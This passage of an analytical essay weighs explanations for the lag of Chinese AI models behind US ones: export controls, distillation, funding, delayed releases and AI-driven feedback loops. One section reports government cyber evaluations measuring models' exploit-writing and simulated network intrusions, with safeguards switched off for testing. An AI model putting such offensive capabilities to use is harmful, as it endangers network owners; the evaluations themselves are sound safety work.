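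The new rules can help test whether computing power is the main cause of the gap, because DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips while Z.ai reportedly depends on access to Nvidia's. If it is the main cause, Z.ai should now lose ground to both DeepSeek and the US companies. The explanation becomes weaker if Chinese companies keep pace despite a growing shortage. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence already doubts that export controls work, because Chinese researchers have become better at adapting their models to domestic hardware.

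Access to chips doesn't guarantee that a developer will be at the frontier. Export controls don't restrict xAI or Meta, yet both were about six months behind in August 2026.

### Training on rivals' outputs

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a follower skip some of the experiments and data collection that the leader had to pay for. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from US models. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

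The public evidence is indirect. The forum post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* expresses a strong suspicion that Z.ai distilled the model from Claude Opus. It argues that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but worse on unusual ones, so benchmarks understate how far behind they are. GLM-5.2 did worse on tests that are harder to prepare for. On WeirdML, it was the best open model but only sixteenth overall.

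Kimi K3's results are even more uneven. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best US models at writing exploits. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target in 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

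The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible because the public versions of the US models have safeguards against requests to write exploits, so anyone who collects their answers to train a model would get few good examples. The two institutes switched off some of those safeguards for their tests. Moonshot may also have put less effort into cybersecurity.

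Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets followers learn from each new closed model and so speed up whenever the leaders do. In a take-off, the gap in benchmark points would therefore grow while the lag in months stayed much the same, so the lag alone would not reveal the take-off. If US companies kept their best models for internal research, followers could no longer learn from them.

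US companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning. If distillation has kept the lag short, Chinese models that begin training after these changes should fall further behind even if their chip supply doesn't change. If the lag stays the same, either the defences don't work or distillation mattered less than US officials believe.

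### Money, staff and data

Chinese AI companies are also small and poor by US standards. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and salaries at Chinese AI companies were roughly an eighth of those at US ones, according to Qian. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Lea thinks a price war could keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030.

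Qian expects differences in staff to matter little over the next few years, and sees no large Chinese advantage in data. American and Chinese developers train on much the same web pages, only about 1.1% of which are in Chinese. The later stages of training need specialised tasks and expert answers, which cost more to produce. Qian cites an estimate that these stages took 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. China's industry for producing these tasks and answers is still at an early stage.

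If specialised data is the bottleneck, Chinese models should be furthest behind on long tasks that use tools and closest on exam questions. CAISI found this pattern, but tuning and distillation could also produce it. Z.ai's next models may soon provide a better test, because the company should be able to afford far more staff and data. Its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, and it plans to raise more capital. If those models still do no better on PortBench, a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle.

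### Delayed open releases

Open-weight models can also fall behind because developers publish the weights late or not at all. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. At 14 points a year, an 11-day delay adds only 0.4 points to the gap. But Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, which removes it from the open-weight comparison.

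Withholding a model's weights lengthens the lag between open and closed models but not the lag between China and the US, so this explanation is easy to check. In Epoch AI's data for late May, the best Chinese model was Kimi K2.6, which is open. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an online service, scored 2.5 points lower. Delayed open releases by Chinese companies therefore explained none of the lag between open and closed models at that time. If more of those companies follow Alibaba, the two lags should begin to differ.

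US companies also keep models private, which hides part of their lead. CAISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview and found that it scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

### A feedback loop among the leaders

Qian mentions recursive self-improvement as one way the US could extend its lead. The best evidence for it is METR's judgement that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace and Chinese companies had not, a lag of four months would grow to eight within a year.

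The frontier as a whole has sped up much less than Anthropic. The top ECI score rose about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. If a rival kept gaining 14 points a year, a four-month lag would grow by only about two months over a year. The estimated lag varies by as much depending on how catching up is defined, so the stable estimates from 2026 are weak evidence against a loop.

Other US companies make a better comparison because export controls don't apply to them. A loop confined to Anthropic should leave Google, Meta and xAI further behind, along with the Chinese companies. In the autumn of 2026, Google moved closer to the top, while the best Chinese models slipped on the Artificial Analysis index. This pattern points to a cause that affects Chinese companies in particular, but it also fits a loop that several leading US companies share, since Google could be one of them.

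### Causes that act together

Several of these causes would reinforce one another. AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test ideas, so export controls would also weaken any feedback loop in China. A US company that uses its best model only for its own research speeds up its feedback loop and prevents rivals from distilling the model. More money would help a Chinese company hire staff and buy data, but US rules limit how many chips it could buy.

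The available data rule out delayed open releases as the cause of the lag in May 2026, and they show that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of at least some Chinese models. They don't distinguish tuning from distillation, because both produce good results on familiar tests and worse results on unfamiliar ones. They also can't show how much of the remaining lag comes from chips, money or a feedback loop, because the companies with the most chips also have the most money and the best models to use in research.

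The timing of events will help only a little in explaining why a gap widened. Kimi K3 fell in the rankings before Anthropic described its new defences in October, so those defences did not cause its fall. But the tighter rules on renting chips, the defences against distillation and several strong US models all arrived within a few months of each other. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, each will be a plausible reason.

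Smaller US developers of open-weight models could help to distinguish between these causes, because export controls don't restrict them but they can't use the leaders' internal models. One of them, Thinking Machines, released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026, which scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index as a small Qwen model that was several months older. If such companies keep up with the frontier while Chinese ones fall behind, export controls become the more likely cause. If both groups fall behind, the cause is more likely to be money, restrictions on distillation or a feedback loop inside the leading companies.
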